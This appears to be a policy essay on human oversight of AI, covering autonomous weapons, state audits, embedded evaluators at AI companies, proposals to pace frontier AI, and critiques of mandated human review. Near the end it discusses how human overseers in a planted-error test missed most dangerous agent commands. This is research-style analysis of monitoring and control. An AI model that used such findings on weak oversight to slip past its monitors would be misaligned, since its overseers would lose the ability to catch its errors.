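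In September a group of government experts agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. It covers a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and attack a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that this leaves important questions open. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a separate system may fire. The combination can change between attacks, so people can't always say in advance what counts as the weapon. Because the description covers anything "capable" of working this way, it might include equipment that could contribute to an attack but isn't itself a weapon.

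The agreed wording also doesn't specify how much a person must do to intervene. An officer who spends a few seconds accepting a recommended target has intervened in some sense, and somebody may have done this before the Minab strike. If negotiators want human intervention to be meaningful, they will have to specify what the person must know and how much time they must be given to decide.

Whether a ban on autonomous weapons should lapse depends on the reason for it. If the concern is that machines can't tell civilians from soldiers, there would be reason to allow a machine that did this better than human soldiers. Its accuracy would make no difference if the concern is that a person should answer for a killing, or that soldiers should be able to refuse to fire on a crowd. Negotiators should state their reasons for a ban, because someone will eventually offer them a more accurate weapon.

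#### Illinois's audits

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of companies that develop the most capable AI models, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An independent audit is valuable because the auditor doesn't work for the company, so the requirement shouldn't lapse when AI gets better at auditing. AI could do most of the reading, as long as the audited company didn't build that AI and a person at the auditing firm is responsible for the conclusions.

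#### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group to agree on a "Manchester Compact" based on the principle that people must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
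- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham fears that AI may soon improve itself in ways that people can't fully understand or be sure of controlling. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the AI Security Institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. If researchers found such proof, people would have less need to supervise each step of AI development.

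Burnham also argues that elected governments should shape AI's future. That argument would hold even if safety research were perfect, so the principle that people should "always" be in control makes more sense for political authority than for routine checks. The guardrails don't specify which tasks people would have to do themselves. One country might employ hundreds of inspectors and another might give a single minister the power to shut a system down, and both could say that people were in control. The institute plans to publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

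### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies before any law requires it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. It compared these staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

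OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right, because examiners have legal powers and a bank can't send them away, while these evaluators depend on agreements with the companies they assess. The right to redact can also matter a great deal, as it did in METR's October assessment of Anthropic. A law could guarantee access and let a regulator settle disputes over what to publish.

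AI will have to help with this work, because six people can't read the records of more than a billion agent decisions a month. The evaluators could still choose what to examine, use models that the company doesn't control and check some of the results themselves. They are there mainly because they are independent, so better AI isn't a reason to remove them.

### Amodei's proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) proposes writing embedded evaluators into law. The legislation would also include risk assessments, testing and auditing, measures to pace frontier AI, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI, which then does the same). The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because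 authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The wait would give people time to learn what a new model does before it starts to shape its successor. The length of tasks that models can complete has recently doubled about every 110 days, so even the longest proposed wait is shorter than one doubling period. The wait's value would depend on how testers used it. Legislators should be ready to shorten it if tests become faster and more reliable, and to lengthen it if testers are still finding serious problems after three months.

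The government's power to block training is different because it rests partly on the public's right to decide which risks to accept. That power shouldn't lapse just because AI becomes better than officials at estimating those risks. Officials could use AI's estimates and still decide for themselves whether to block training.

Critics have attacked the source of the proposals as much as their content. When the first essay in the series appeared in September, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to suit itself. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026)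 describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

A law that Congress writes and a regulator enforces is less open to Karpf's objection than a company's voluntary promise. But a speed limit could still favour the leader, because rivals would also have to wait and might find it harder to catch up. Members of Congress could ask themselves whether they would support the same rule if the company in last place had proposed it.

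### The case against requiring a human overseer

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), examined 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, and others require that officials' involvement be meaningful. Green argues that people can't do the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore legitimize flawed algorithms by letting governments use them as long as a person has some control over the final decision.

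Suppose a benefits agency wants to use a fraud-detection program, and 400 of the 1,000 families it flags are innocent. A legislature might well forbid the program, but if the law only requires a caseworker to confirm each case, the agency can use it. If caseworkers catch 10% of the mistakes, 40 innocent families keep their benefits and 360 lose them. The caseworkers reduce the program's errors, but the agency can use the program only because the law treats their review as a safeguard.

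In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the person nearest an automated system, here the caseworker, to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. If the system fails, that person takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and the system's makers keep their reputation.

A 2018 crash in Arizona fits this description: one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was looking at a phone. The driver was clearly at fault, but Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

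Elish's point also weakens the argument from answerability. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. If an approver has two minutes for a decision that takes 20, the public learns very little about why a failure happened from punishing them.

Defenders of these rules can reply that removing the caseworkers would leave innocent families with nobody to talk to. That is a good argument for letting families appeal to a person with time to investigate, but a much weaker one for having caseworkers rush through every case.

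A better reply is to require evidence that the oversight works. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence for its planned form of human oversight. The agency could go ahead only after the public reviewed and approved the plan. A regulator could also require planted-error tests like the one Anthropic ran on Claude Code, and compare the overseers' results with those of an automatic check. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands, so by that standard they would not have counted as a safeguard by themselves.

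The regulator should choose the planted errors, since a company could plant obvious ones. A good score would not prove that overseers can catch kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, but it would be better evidence of their ability than a job description. The test would also show when a person no longer adds anything to an automatic check.

Lawmakers can also assign blame according to how much control each person had. They could hold the manager who set the workload responsible, and protect an overseer who had no realistic chance of noticing the fault. Managers would then have a reason to ask for fewer approvals and allow more time for each.

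When people keep a task so that someone is answerable for it, or as a check on power, the test should be whether they could refuse a bad decision, not how many planted errors they catch. An officer in a nuclear chain of command, or an executive who signs safety cases, may go years without facing a decision they ought to refuse. For the executive, a regulator could ask whether anyone in that position has ever delayed a release, what the company did next, and whether that person still works there.
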